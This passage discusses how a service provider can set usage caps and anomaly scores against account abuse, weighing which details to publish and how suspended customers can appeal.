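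A limit based on a simple count is difficult to keep secret. If the operator suspends accounts as soon as they exceed a fixed number, an abuser can find the number by sending messages from one account until it is suspended. At $20 per account, this test costs $20. The operator could give each account a random threshold between 180 and 260 messages a day, but an abuser who learned the range could send 179 a day without being suspended. To collect a million answers in 30 days, the abuser would then need 187 accounts instead of 152, which adds only $700 to the cost.

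Secrecy is more valuable for an anomaly score than for a cap. If a campaign's operators learned that a detector relied on regular timing, they could add random delays within an afternoon, while most legitimate users couldn't do much with the same information. So a provider can reasonably publish its caps, possible responses and appeal process, but keep the details of its scores private.

When a secret score leads to a suspension, the provider can give the customer a general reason, such as suspected account sharing, without revealing every signal behind it. The customer can then explain, for example, that the logins came from a home and an office. If even the general reason would help abusers too much, an independent reviewer could examine the full evidence in confidence, but the customer would have to trust the reviewer to notice any mistake.
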